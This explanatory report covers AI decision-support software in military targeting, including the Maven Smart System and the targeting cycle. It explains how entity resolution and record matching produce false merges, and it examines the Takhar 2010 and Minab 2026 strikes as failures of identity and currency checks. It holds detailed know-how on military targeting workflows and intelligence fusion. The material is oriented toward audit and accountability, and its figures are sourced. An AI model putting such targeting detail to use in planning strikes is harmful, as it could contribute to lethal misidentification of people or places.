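# Machine-learning decision support in military intelligence and targeting: how it links and predicts, and what human review can catch

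## What intelligence-fusion software does in a targeting centre

Intelligence fusion means combining reports, images, intercepted signals and databases into one picture. For most of the last century, armed forces did this with maps, telephones and large staffs. Over the past decade, the United States and several other countries have moved much of the work to machine-learning software, which learns patterns from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. The software marks vehicles in satellite images, links reports to one another, and displays the results on a map where an officer can propose targets for attack.

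Intelligence-fusion software is usually called an AI decision-support system. It uses machine learning to organise information or recommend action, while a human formally decides. How effective that decision is as a check depends on what the person sees, how long they have to review it, and whether they could find out that the record is wrong. Anyone judging a particular strike afterwards needs to know which steps the software performed and where a person signed off.

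### The targeting cycle

Militaries attack planned targets through a repeating staff procedure called the targeting cycle. Services divide it up differently, but it can be described in eight steps. A commander gives guidance on the campaign's purpose, its priorities and what is off limits. Analysts develop targets by recording what a building, unit or person is, where it is, and why attacking it would serve the guidance. Someone then nominates the target by proposing it for attack, and it joins a ranked list. Validation is the check that the target matches its record and that the force may lawfully attack it. Planners choose a weapon and something to deliver it, based on the intended effect as well as the target, because putting a building out of use for a week takes different weapons from destroying what is inside. A commander with the authority approves the strike, a crew carries it out,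 and analysts assess the result, which informs the next list.

For air strikes, the American version of this process takes 72 hours from guidance to the first flight. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), breaks down the timetable. Guidance takes the first 12 hours, and target development and nomination take the next 24. Choosing weapons and allocating aircraft takes 30 hours, starting 12 hours before the target list is finished. Staff then spend six hours writing the air tasking order, the document that assigns every flight for a day. The timetable dates from the Vietnam War, and the Air Force repeated it in a 2024 manual. Targets that turn up too late go through a separate "dynamic" procedure, which can handle only a few because commanders hold back only a few aircraft for it.

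The table below shows what the software does and what a person does at each step. The middle column covers the software and follows two descriptions of the main American system, one by Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco and the other in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington think tank. The right-hand column gives the human act, which should be traceable to a named person.

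| Step | What the software does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Supplies background reports, little else | Commander sets aims, priorities and limits |
| Target development | Labels objects in imagery and connects reports | Analyst accepts, corrects or rejects the labels and links |
| Nomination | Moves the record into a shared workflow | Officer proposes the target |
| Validation | Displays the evidence, with friendly forces and civilians nearby | Analyst and lawyer confirm identity and lawfulness |
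| Weapon choice | Ranks available aircraft or guns by time, distance and fuel | Planner picks one |
| Approval | Holds the order until someone approves it | Commander with authority signs |
| Strike | Sends target data and the fire order to the unit | Crew or gun line carries it out |
| Assessment | Brings in video and images of the result | Analyst judges what the strike did |

An inspector should be able to identify the person and the time for every entry in that last column. A log that shows only the final approval leaves out the analyst who accepted a label two days earlier, and that earlier decision may well have introduced the mistake.

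A modern system also combines the steps on one screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated one publicly in March 2026, and the trade news article *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (DefenseScoop, 2026) quotes him at length. A few mouse clicks turn an object on the map into a "detection", which goes into a workflow. The software then proposes ways to strike it, and the user picks one and acts on it. The quoted remarks do not mention validation. That step may well happen elsewhere, since a sales-style demonstration is not a record of procedure, but a reviewer would want to be shown it on the screen.

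### Six functions, and the line between advice and a weapon

There is no agreed definition of a decision-support system in the literature, as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco concede. They define one by six functions, all of which it must perform:

- Ingest: take in sensor reports, imagery, troop positions, weather, orders, chat messages and social media, connect them, and keep the resulting knowledge base up to date in something near real time.
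- Generate: produce information fitted to one user's job. An artillery officer at a corps headquarters gets the likely threats, their priority, and the units best placed to engage them.
- Enable: let users build their own displays, reports and workflows.
- Automate: carry out the routine steps that follow a decision, such as writing and sending an order in the right format.
- Share: pass some or all of the knowledge base to other authorised users, filtered by classification and need.
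- Interface: exchange data directly with other military systems, so that nobody has to retype it.

Most of this would serve a logistics office as well as a targeting cell, and the bulk of *Beyond Targeting* concerns ammunition supply and flight planning. Three of the functions deserve closer attention from anyone reviewing a strike. "Enable" covers redesigning the workflow so that steps once done in sequence happen at the same time. A unit's procedure on the day of a strike may therefore differ from its manual, and the reviewer needs the workflow as it stood that day. "Automate" and "interface" together shorten the process after approval. Once a human approves, the American system sends the target data and the fire order directly to the software that controls Army and Marine artillery. Retyping the data was slow and introduced errors, but it also gave one more person a chance to notice that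 a coordinate looked odd.

Decision-support software differs from an autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has switched it on. Versions of such weapons have existed for decades. The Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems of the 1980s could engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically when their operators activated that mode. With decision support, a person has to act between the recommendation and the attack. Palantir, the company that builds the American system, relies on this distinction. The German news report *Palantir*, from heise online, includes the company's statement that humans are responsible for selecting and authorising targets. A former senior defence official complained to DefenseScoop that viewers of Stanley's demonstration had wrongly concluded that AI was running the war in the Middle East.

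That is correct by definition, but the definition requires only that a human act take place. A person who approves everything within seconds meets it as fully as one who reopens the file. In practice, the two differ in whether they could refuse approval for a good reason and sometimes did so.

### The Maven Smart System

The American Maven Smart System is the best documented system of its kind. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to detect, tag and track objects in drone video. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, the military had collected more video than its analysts could watch, and according to CSIS some of it was never reviewed. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data-integration company, replaced it.

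"Maven" now refers both to the wider programme, which includes the computer-vision models that recognise objects, and to the Maven Smart System, the platform that displays those models' output alongside many other feeds. Accounts often conflate the two. The Middle East command's version of the platform had 179 data sources in 2024, by a count that CSIS takes from the journalist Katrina Manson's book on the project. From 2022 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency produced the vision models, while the Pentagon's digital and AI office paid for the platform's licences and managed its text functions. A false label on a commander's screen could therefore come from a different organisation from the one that ran the platform.

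The platform became known through its use by the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps. The corps first tried it in August 2020, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that the test "did not go especially well". Two years later, the platform was central to how the corps handled targets. The most quoted figure about Maven, that 20 people now do targeting work that took 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war, comes from the corps's use of it.

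The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory and CSET had analysed the system together by 2024, so CSET's later papers are citing CSET's own finding. CSIS quotes what appears to be the same assessment, and its wording is narrower than the slogan. According to the assessment, the corps's targeting cell of roughly 20 people in the Scarlet Dragon exercise series could match the performance of the 2003 cell for time-critical targets (those that must be struck before they move or vanish), which drew on more than 2,000 staff. The date is unsettled, since CSIS places the exercises in 2023 and 2024 and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco place the achievement in 2022.

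The comparison is between an exercise and a war twenty years apart, and sensors and communications improved in that time, so software cannot account for all of the difference. It is still decent evidence that far fewer people can process a similar number of targets, because the gap in staffing is so large that much of it would remain after a generous allowance for those other factors. The quoted passage gives no error rate for either cell, so it is not evidence of how many targets were correctly identified.

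The number of users has grown quickly since. In 2025, the head of the geospatial agency said there were 20,000 active users. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reports that James Mazol, a deputy under secretary of defense, put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. Palantir claims that the number doubles every six months, which roughly fits the official figures. However, all these figures come from people promoting the system, and none comes with a definition of a user. The Marine Corps gave a more specific count. Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, reports that some 5,500 Marines used it in one month last summer. Many users do no targeting work. Marines now file routine situation reports through the system, and Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, cites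 the AI chief's claim that it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data systems.

Training has had to catch up with this growth. *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training*, from the U.S. Army, describes plans for a standard eight-hour operator course, and the official in charge of the training plan attributes the hurry to the speed of the rollout. Eight hours may be enough to learn the controls, but a reviewer should ask what further preparation a person had before the unit let them accept labels or nominate targets.

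The first large contract for the platform, in May 2024, covered five of the eleven combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations by region or function. By March 2026 all eleven used it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). On 1 October the Marine Corps opened accounts to authorised personnel at all levels, according to Vincent's *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (2026). When reporters asked in the summer whether every command also had access to the platform's latest tools, a Pentagon official did not answer directly.

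It is harder to establish whether Maven has become a "program of record", a formally approved acquisition programme with its own line in the defence budget. Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the change in a memo of 9 March 2026 and set a deadline of the end of the fiscal year, in September. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026) reported that in August the department was "continuing to evaluate programmatic options" and that its budget papers requested more than $1.5 billion to widen access. By late November, there was no reliable public confirmation that the transition was complete. Feinberg's memo tied the new status to "rigorous testing and evaluation standards" and to clear lines of accountability, so an inspector should not assume that these were in place on schedule.

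The records are also hard to follow. The March memo moved responsibility from the geospatial agency to the digital and AI office, which the Pentagon renamed the Super Intelligence Office in November. Existing programmes continue unchanged, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. In *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026), outside experts urge the office to publish more about itself, as its predecessor used to.

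Other forces have similar systems. Ukraine's Delta gathers battlefield information from many sources onto a shared map. Journalists report that Israel's Gospel proposes buildings and other structures as targets, and that its Lavender system marks individual people as suspected fighters. NATO has used its own version of Maven since 2025, for logistics and battlefield awareness as well as targeting. Adamowski (2026) reports in *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI* that Poland has also signed a contract for Maven.

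### The case its users make

Officers who want these systems usually start by describing the failings of the older method. Stanley says of people watching surveillance video for 16 hours a day: "They get lazy, they get tired, they get distracted, they miss things." Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, estimates that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. On this view, the software gives analysts more time for the work that needs judgement.

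Fusion software could also make targeting safer, an argument that critics tend to underrate. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco recall the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and the 2015 American strike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. Large staffs and elaborate procedures did not prevent either attack. Much target planning is still done in spreadsheets and slides, and when two headquarters work from different versions of a list, civilians or friendly troops can be killed. One shared, current record would remove that danger.

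The software is also meant to speed up targeting. In 2003, one of the two authors watched General Tommy Franks lose patience because targets that were already on file and had become urgent took three or four days to reach an aircraft. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, says AI tools turn work of hours or days into seconds, and promises that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Stanley credits Maven with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days in this year's Iran campaign.

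The evidence that the software speeds up targeting is fairly good, but there is much less evidence for the usual accompanying claim that quality does not suffer. CSIS writes that Maven can quicken targeting decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality" but offers no measurement of either. CSET was more guarded in an earlier review of such systems for commanders. It warned that they tend to fail in settings unlike the ones they learned from, that data about war is scarce, and that predictions about what people will do lack the accurate models that physics supplies for a missile's path. It also listed automation bias, which is relying on an automated recommendation more than its reliability warrants. Sharing a record between headquarters spreads its errors as efficiently as its correct entries.

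### Four terms for error

Measuring quality requires four terms, which can all be illustrated by one example with invented numbers. In the example, an area contains 10,000 trucks, 100 of them carry rocket launchers, and software tries to identify those 100.

The base rate is the share of a population that really has the property in question. Here it is 100 in 10,000, or 1 per cent.

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags. If it flags 90 of the 100 launchers, its sensitivity is 90 per cent.

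Precision is the share of flagged cases that are true. If the system also flags 210 ordinary trucks, 90 of its 300 flags are right, and its precision is 30 per cent.

People choose the threshold, which is the score above which the system flags a case. With a lower threshold, the system will generally flag more launchers but also more ordinary trucks.

The same software on the same day is thus 90 per cent right by one measure and 30 per cent right by another, and a briefing slide may show either figure. According to heise online, Stanley has described giving soldiers new AI tools at about 80 per cent success and using their complaints to improve the tools. The report does not define success. Before relying on such a tool, a commander should find out whether the 80 per cent is the share of launchers it found or the share of flagged trucks that were launchers.

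## Checking how records are joined into people, places and links

The truck example assumed that each flag referred to one truck. A targeting record usually draws on many reports, and a person or a program first has to decide which of them concern the same truck, building or man. Specialists call this entity resolution. It produces an entity, a single record meant to represent one real person, place, object or organisation. Mistakes at this stage are hard to catch later because every later step assumes the entity is correct. For example, an analyst may check carefully whether the man in a file commands a rocket unit without asking whether the file describes only one man.

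### From raw reports to a stored record

The software first extracts names, places, dates and phone numbers from text, and marks objects in images with a time and a position. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (Binette and Steorts, 2020), a review of the statistical literature, divides the rest of the work into four stages. Attribute alignment breaks a string such as "John Smith lives at 23 Main St W." into standard fields. Blocking sorts records into groups that could plausibly match, such as people of the same sex and year of birth, because comparing every pair of records takes too long. Linkage compares the records within each group to determine which refer to the same entity. Canonicalisation merges each set of matched records into one representative record.

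Two of these stages, blocking and canonicalisation, can hide evidence. Software never compares records in different blocks, so a mistyped year of birth can permanently separate two reports about the same man, with no low score to reveal the error. Canonicalisation may choose one of three recorded dates of birth, which hides a conflict that could have exposed a wrong merge. An inspector should ask to see the original records behind the entity, including any that disagree, because nobody can check the merge without them.

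The merged entities go into a knowledge graph, a database of entities and the relationships recorded or inferred between them. Palantir has published the data model of Foundry, its general data platform, and calls it an "ontology". According to Palantir's *Core concepts*, an object type defines a kind of entity or event, a property describes it, a link type defines a relationship between two object types, and an action type defines how an object can change. In an example from Palantir's *Types reference*, JFK and LHR are objects of the type Airport, with name and country as properties.

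Palantir's training material *What is the Foundry Ontology?* explains that each row of a data table becomes an object, each column becomes a property, and joins become links. A join connects two tables wherever they hold the same value. A line between two people on a screen could therefore mean that someone watched them meet, or only that two tables contain the same phone number. Two rows about one man will become two objects unless something merges them first.

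Palantir's *Ontology building* describes the result as, in many settings, a "digital twin" of the organisation. That description is fair for a company's own plant and invoices, which its staff can inspect. A headquarters knows an enemy network mostly through reports, so its graph of that network can only be as good as those reports.

Provenance shows where a piece of information came from, when, and what was done to it. Each property and each link needs its own provenance, because one entity may combine a passport scan with a rumour. Microsoft documents a similar data model in which a relationship can include a confidence value and the date from which it applied, and a property can point to its source data. These fields are optional, so an inspector should check whether the unit fills them in.

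### The match rule

Most statistical matching derives from a rule that the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published in 1969. For each field, the software divides the probability of seeing the observed agreement or disagreement if both records describe the same person by the probability of seeing it if they describe different people. It multiplies these likelihood ratios for all the fields, links the pair if the product exceeds an upper threshold, rejects it if the product falls below a lower one, and sends anything in between to a human. Fellegi and Sunter proved that, for given error rates, no other rule leaves fewer pairs to review.

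Here is the calculation for two records, with invented numbers.

| Field | Result | Probability if same person | Probability if different people | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | agrees | 0.9 | 0.01 | 90 |
| District | agrees | 0.8 | 0.05 | 16 |
| Phone number | disagrees | 0.3 | 0.999 | 0.3 |

The product is about 432, so the observed pattern is about 432 times as likely if the records describe one person as if they describe two. The probability of a match also depends on the prior odds, meaning how common true matches are among the pairs the software compares. If those odds are 1 to 10,000, multiplying them by 432 gives odds of 0.043 to 1, or a probability of about 4 per cent, so about 23 of every 24 such pairs would describe two different people.

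Some products leave out the prior. Health Samurai's *Mathematical details*, the documentation for a tool that matches records about people, gives a formula that turns the ratio into a score between 0 and 1 without it. The pair above would score 0.998. The company rightly warns users to treat the score as a ranking, but an officer who sees only the screen will not see that warning.

The British Ministry of Justice includes the prior in the formula for its own matching software, which compares people's records across prisons, probation and courts. The ministry's *Splink Master Record* explains that pairs of records above a set probability count as one person, who receives a new linked identifier. Anyone shown a match score should find out whether it includes the prior and where the prior came from.

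Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the fields are independent, and Binette and Steorts stress that they often are not. Suppose that the phone numbers in the example had agreed, and that the probability of agreement was 0.7 for records of the same person and 0.001 for records of different people. The ratio for that field would be 700, and the match would be 99 per cent likely. But relatives with the same name in the same district may well share a phone. If one in ten such pairs of different people did, the ratio would fall to 7 and the probability of a match to 50 per cent. In tests that Binette and Steorts cite, assuming independence did harm only where the fields did not distinguish people well. Agreement on a rare name is also much stronger evidence than agreement on a common one, so a matcher that uses one ratio for all names will wrongly merge people with common names.

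### Error rates at scale

A collection of 100,000 records contains about 5 billion possible pairs, so software that wrongly matches only one pair in a million will make about 5,000 false merges. If the records describe 50,000 people with two records each, and the software finds all 50,000 correct merges, about one merge in eleven will still be false. The supplier can nevertheless truthfully advertise an error rate of 0.0001 per cent. Blocking reduces the number of comparisons, but the remaining pairs are the ones that look alike. One bad match can also fuse two complete files, because most systems treat records A and C as the same person if A matches B and B matches C.

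Measured error rates vary widely with the data. The first computerised linkage, by Howard Newcombe and colleagues in Canada in 1959, matched 34,138 birth records against 114,471 marriage records. It found about 98.3 per cent of the true matches, and about 0.7 per cent of its links were wrong. These official records gave the family names of both spouses, which is far more than most intelligence reports offer.

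Sanctions lists are a closer comparison. OpenSanctions merges lists of sanctioned people, politicians and companies from 293 sources in 45 jurisdictions, and its analysts have judged hundreds of thousands of candidate pairs. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) used those judgements to compare OpenSanctions' rule-based matcher with language models. The matcher had a sensitivity of 99.4 per cent and a precision of 84.5 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-4o, the best performer, reached 99.1 and 98.8 per cent.

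The difference is larger than it looks, because more than three-quarters of the test pairs were true matches. Going by Smith and colleagues' error counts, the rule-based matcher wrongly joined about 62 per cent of the pairs that were really different entities, and GPT-4o about 4 per cent. These were hard cases, since blocking had already removed the easy ones. A third of the dataset consists of automatic matches that are always correct, which inflates the sensitivity and precision figures but does not affect these error rates. The rule-based matcher's errors were also partly deliberate, because OpenSanctions set its threshold low to miss almost nothing and relied on analysts to reject the bad matches. A unit that used such a matcher without analysts would have no one to remove them.

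Language models do not always match records better than simple rules. On 2,194 pairs of product listings, *When Do LLMs Actually Help?* (2026) found that a language model did about as well as a simple word-overlap rule, but the two made different mistakes. The rule alone was wrong on 64 pairs, the model alone on 67, and both on 41, so a person who correctly settled just the 131 disagreements would have left only 41 errors. A targeting centre could copy this check with little effort. Adding examples and guidance about product codes to the model's instructions made it worse, cutting sensitivity from 90 to 85 per cent, which is a reason to repeat the test whenever someone edits the instructions.

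More worryingly, language models can accept more false matches as a file grows. Han, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Growing Clusters Lower the Bar*, asked eight models whether a new record belonged to a particular French company. They kept the new record fixed and varied only how many confirmed records of the company the model saw. With one confirmed record, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 wrongly accepted 0.5 per cent of records from similarly named companies. With sixteen, it accepted 24.5 per cent. For the six open models, the rate rose by 13.5 to 32.3 percentage points. All the models also accepted more true matches. In the open models, where the team could measure it, the change came mostly from answering yes more often, with only a slight improvement in telling true matches from false ones.

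Three of the models accepted records that they would have rejected if they had compared them with each confirmed record separately, so a reviewer would have no single record to check the match against. One wrong merge also made others more likely. After the team replaced one record in a file of four with an intruder's, the model Qwen2.5-32B accepted 55 per cent of the intruder's other records, up from 31 per cent.

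Han and colleagues studied companies, and the effect of file size disappeared in the Czech and Bulgarian data, where one record with a full address was enough to identify the firm. Intelligence files on people look more like the French case, because a single report seldom identifies anyone beyond doubt. If the result carries over to people, the files on those a force has watched longest will contain the most records belonging to somebody else. In the experiments, setting the threshold beforehand on pairs with known answers helped, but checking the files afterwards did not. An inspector should therefore ask for that set of pairs and for results broken down by file size.

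### What false merges and false splits look like

A false merge joins two real people or places into one entity. It can leave contradictions in the record, such as two national ID numbers, two fathers, or one man in two towns within the same hour. Smith and colleagues describe two men named Khalid Mehmood on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons. The men have different ID numbers, different fathers and addresses in different cities, yet the rule-based matcher gave the pair a score of 0.98. An inspector would see the conflict by comparing the two original records, but might miss it in a merged record that kept only one value for each field.

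Activity after a recorded death is another sign of a possible mistake. *You Never Die Twice* (2014), by Reprieve, a legal charity that campaigns against drone strikes, uses media reports of American strikes on listed men and counts some who "died" as many as seven times. The media reports cannot show whether the mistake lay in the identity or in the news of the death. Either way, no one should rely on a file that records a second death until someone has explained the first.

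A false split, which leaves one real person or place as two entities, is harder to see than a false merge because each half looks consistent. Typical signs are similar names and complementary gaps, such as one entity with a phone number but no address and another with an address but no phone number. Splits can be as dangerous as merges. If a clinic appears by name on a list of protected sites but as an unnamed building in the target file, a search of the target file will not show that it is protected. Inspectors can look for splits by searching on position and date as well as name.

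Sometimes nobody can tell whether two records describe the same person. Binette and Steorts reproduce records of people killed in El Salvador's civil war, which a United Nations commission collected from witnesses years later. One record gives the name Julian Andres Ramos Rojas and another gives "Jiliam Rmaos", both killed on the same day in the same municipality. Scanning software had garbled the surname in the second record. The records may describe one man, or a father and son. A system that must label such a pair a match or a non-match discards this doubt, and an analyst who opens the file a year later cannot tell that the decision was uncertain.

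Transliteration causes both missed and false matches, because one Arabic name can have many Latin spellings and different names can share one. In the OpenSanctions tests, the language models' errors clustered in names written in different scripts and in small data-entry mistakes, such as a date one day out, which the models took as proof that the records described two different people. Only 0.1 per cent of the entities in the dataset have a main name in Arabic script, so 98 or 99 per cent accuracy on it is weak evidence that the models would work well in Iraq or Yemen. Each record should keep the name in its original script beside every Latin version, because without it no one can tell whether two spellings came from the same name.

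### Phones, links and guilt by association

Software infers links between people mainly from calls, from being in the same place, and from shared attributes such as an address or a vehicle. The screen will usually show a link as a single line, even when it depends on several claims. For example, to conclude that one man takes orders from another because their phones were in contact, an analyst must believe that the first man was using one phone, that the second was using the other, and that the call concerned orders. If each claim is 90 per cent likely and they are independent, the probability that all three are true is only 73 per cent.

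To check a link based on location, the reviewer needs to know the distance and time window the software used, and how many other phones met the same test. Two phones being near the same market on six Fridays may mean very little if four hundred other phones were there too.

The best-documented case of two men's identities being merged through a phone is an American strike in Takhar province, northern Afghanistan. On 2 September 2010, missiles hit a car in a convoy there and killed ten people. The intended target was Muhammad Amin, the Taliban's shadow deputy governor of the province. Clark (2011) concluded in *The Takhar attack*, an investigation for the Afghanistan Analysts Network, that the strike had instead killed Zabet Amanullah, a former Taliban commander who had laid down his arms in 2001 and was working on his nephew's campaign for parliament.

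Extracts from the investigation in emptywheel's *Killing Democracy with Bad Intelligence* (2011) show how analysts joined the files. Information from a detainee led them to Amin, and they mapped the phones around him. They came to believe that Amin had taken over the SIM card of a Kabul number he used to call, and that he now went by the name Zabet Amanullah. From then on, they treated all activity on that phone as Amin's.

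Amin later said that he and Amanullah had spoken by phone about two days before the strike. If the monitoring caught that call, the record included a conversation between two men whom the analysts believed to be one person. Nobody looked into Amanullah's biography, although he was a prominent local figure. *Pretty Unreal* (Foust, 2011) quotes a reply by the network in which a senior special forces officer explains that his unit was "targeting the telephones", not tracking names.

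The military never accepted this account. Ten days after the strike, ISAF Joint Command said in *Assessment of civilian casualties in Takhar complete* (2010) that it was very confident the target had been in the car. In *Afghan Raids Common, But What If Target Is Wrong?* (2011), a NATO spokesman told NPR that "multiple sources of intelligence" had confirmed the man's identity and that the coalition had tracked him for nearly six months. The military said it had proof but could not release it.

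However, the researcher Michael Semple found Amin alive in Pakistan and interviewed him, and Clark checked Amin's account against what the special forces had told her about him and against two independent sources. The public evidence strongly favours Clark. Human analysts made the merge years before Maven, but any system that files a phone's activity under a person can make the same kind of merge. If the man with the phone was the wrong man from the start, the six months of tracking added no evidence about his identity.

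In the record, a shared or reassigned phone appears as one number under several entities, as a sudden change in whom the phone calls and where it is overnight, or as an attribution with no start date and no stated reason. An inspector should ask who linked the number to the person, when, and on what evidence other than the phone itself.

Guilt by association can start from a true link. According to the provincial governor, Amanullah did stay in touch with some Taliban fighters but was no insurgent. Doctors, shopkeepers and cousins have such contacts too. The warning signs are a link labelled "associate" with no recorded event to support it, or a suspicion based entirely on the people around someone. In the assessment after the Takhar strike, an Italian general asked "why an election official or candidate was traveling with a known terrorist". He treated the pairing as evidence against the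 candidate, but it was equally a reason to doubt that the other man was a terrorist. Some systems also use such links to compute scores for individuals, and a reviewer may not see the links behind a score.

### One source counted twice

Two independent reports are much stronger evidence than one, so software that counts the same report twice will overstate the probability. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the prior odds that a building is a weapons store are 1 to 100, and that an informant's report is 20 times as likely if it is one as if it is not. The report raises the probability to about 17 per cent. If the same informant also talks to an allied service, whose summary enters the database as a separate report, the software multiplies the odds by 20 again and raises the probability to 80 per cent, even though there is no new evidence about the building.

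Public sanctions data have the same problem. The lists overlap heavily, and one entity in the OpenSanctions data appears in 28 datasets. Several of those entries may be based on a single government's investigation.

In a targeting file, the signs are reports with the same unusual wording or misspelling, events with identical times, and citations that lead to other summaries instead of to an intercept, an image or a named interview. Reviewers can't see some of these signs without good provenance records. Those records should trace information back to the original collection and show both when the event happened and when someone entered it. They should also log every merge and the person or program that made it, as OpenSanctions does for its analysts' decisions, so that a later reviewer can undo it. The dates also matter because a link that was right when someone entered it may now be out of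 date.

An inspector can then trace each report to its origin and count the origins instead of the reports. NATO's "multiple sources" in Takhar count as more than one only if at least one of them identified the man without relying on the phone.

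## Checking that a target record is current: the Minab school strike

A target record built from good sources and correct merges can still be wrong if the place has changed since it was described. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, on a school day. The building had once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), Iran's most powerful military force, and American target records still listed it as part of the base. More than 150 people died, most of them children.

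The Pentagon has investigated the strike but has not published its findings. Public knowledge of the cause comes mainly from Bloomberg and CNN, whose sources spoke anonymously. Bloomberg interviewed officials involved in the inquiry, and the Los Angeles Times carried two of its articles, *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) in June and *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* later that year. CNN cited three people familiar with the decisions in a July report, which the news site SAN summarises, and followed it that month with an article by Cohen, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence*. Many other outlets have repeated these accounts, but their reports trace back to the same two organisations. Outsiders cannot tell whether some of the same people spoke to both.

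### How the school became a target

| Date | What happened | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | The school building and the naval base stand in one compound | Satellite images |
| By 2016 | A fence separates them, and the school has its own entrance | Satellite images |
| 2017–2018 | The dividing walls are complete, and the site has painted walls, a football pitch and play markings | Satellite images |
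| 2019 | An analyst notes changes at the site in a tool with no connection to the official target database | Unnamed officials, to Bloomberg |
| After 2019 | Analysts review the building several more times, and nobody updates the database | Unnamed officials, to Bloomberg |
| February 2026 | Planners finish the target list in a hurry, and commanders approve targets despite alerts that the intelligence is old | Unnamed officials, to Bloomberg on the hurry and to CNN on the alerts |
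| 28 February 2026 | American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, and two missiles hit the school | Unnamed officials; missile fragments at the site |

Anyone can check the first three rows against commercial images. By 2016 the watchtowers were gone and the school had three public entrances, according to SAN's *Report finds targeting mistake led to US strike on Iran girls’ school*.

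American responsibility for the strike is also well supported. Reuters reported on 5 March that an initial military inquiry had found it likely (recalled in Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The New York Times reported the same preliminary finding on 11 March, and The Washington Post (2026) confirmed it with its own two sources. PolitiFact describes missile fragments near the school that carried a Defense Department code. There is much less public evidence for how the mistake happened, and the rows from 2019 to February 2026 rely entirely on unnamed sources.

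### Two databases and a note outside both

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, maintains the official records that American planners use to develop targets. According to a New York Times report carried by the Oman Observer as *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026), officers at Central Command, the American headquarters for the Middle East, used outdated DIA data to create the coordinates for the strike.

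The Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB) dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people entering updates by hand. The agency is building an AI-supported replacement, the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS). The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises the June Bloomberg article, reports that MARS is years late, that Congress's auditors criticised the arrangements in 2020, and that at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old.

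MARS will not solve the problem of outdated records by itself. According to SAN's summary of the CNN report, the outdated intelligence on Iran came from both databases, which suggests that the new one also held old entries. Moving a 2013 description to a modern platform does not update it, but may make it look more trustworthy.

The 2019 note is an example of the false split described earlier. One system listed the site as a naval facility, while another recorded that it had changed. Because the two records were not linked, no software or planner detected the contradiction.

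It is harder to explain why the later reviews changed nothing, because Bloomberg's sources do not describe what the reviewers had to check. A reviewer can properly confirm coordinates, or estimate how much explosive a roof can withstand, without asking who uses the building. If each review also reset a "last reviewed" date, the record would have looked well maintained. An inspector therefore needs to know what each reviewer checked and when.

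The accounts of the imagery conflict as well. According to The Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper that summarises the second Bloomberg article, the New York Times found that targeting staff had used satellite images that were about seven years old and did not show the school. Images of that age would date from about 2019, but public images showed the fence by 2016 and the playground markings in 2018. Either the staff's images were older than reported, or they showed a school and nobody recognised it. Newer images would fix the first problem but not necessarily the second. The image files would settle the question, since each should include the date it was taken.

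### The pace of the first day

More than 1,000 targets in 24 hours is about one every 86 seconds. Stanley's figure of 13,000 targets in 38 days works out at about 340 a day, so the first day ran at roughly three times the campaign's average. (O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the 13,000 at the one-month mark, which would make the average slightly higher.)

Officials told Bloomberg that the administration's demand for an overwhelming first blow left less time to finalise targets. Staff had once needed hours to prepare lists of proposed targets and assess how they fitted the operation's aims, but much of that work now took several minutes in Maven. The site was entered into Maven with its old classification, and the platform listed it among the recommended targets for the first day.

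A force can check planned targets long before it attacks them, so it can strike at a high rate without having to check at the same rate. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, contrasted targets that appear in an emergency with those already on file, telling Bloomberg, "A rush to hit pre-planned targets just isn't the same thing." The naval base had been on file for years, and the United States chose the date of the attack.

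Suppose, as an illustrative figure, that an analyst needs two hours to check a fixed site by getting a recent image, comparing it with the old one and searching public sources. Checking a thousand sites would take 2,000 hours, or one working week for 50 analysts. That would be a substantial effort in the last few days, but only a handful of people would be needed if the work were spread over several months.

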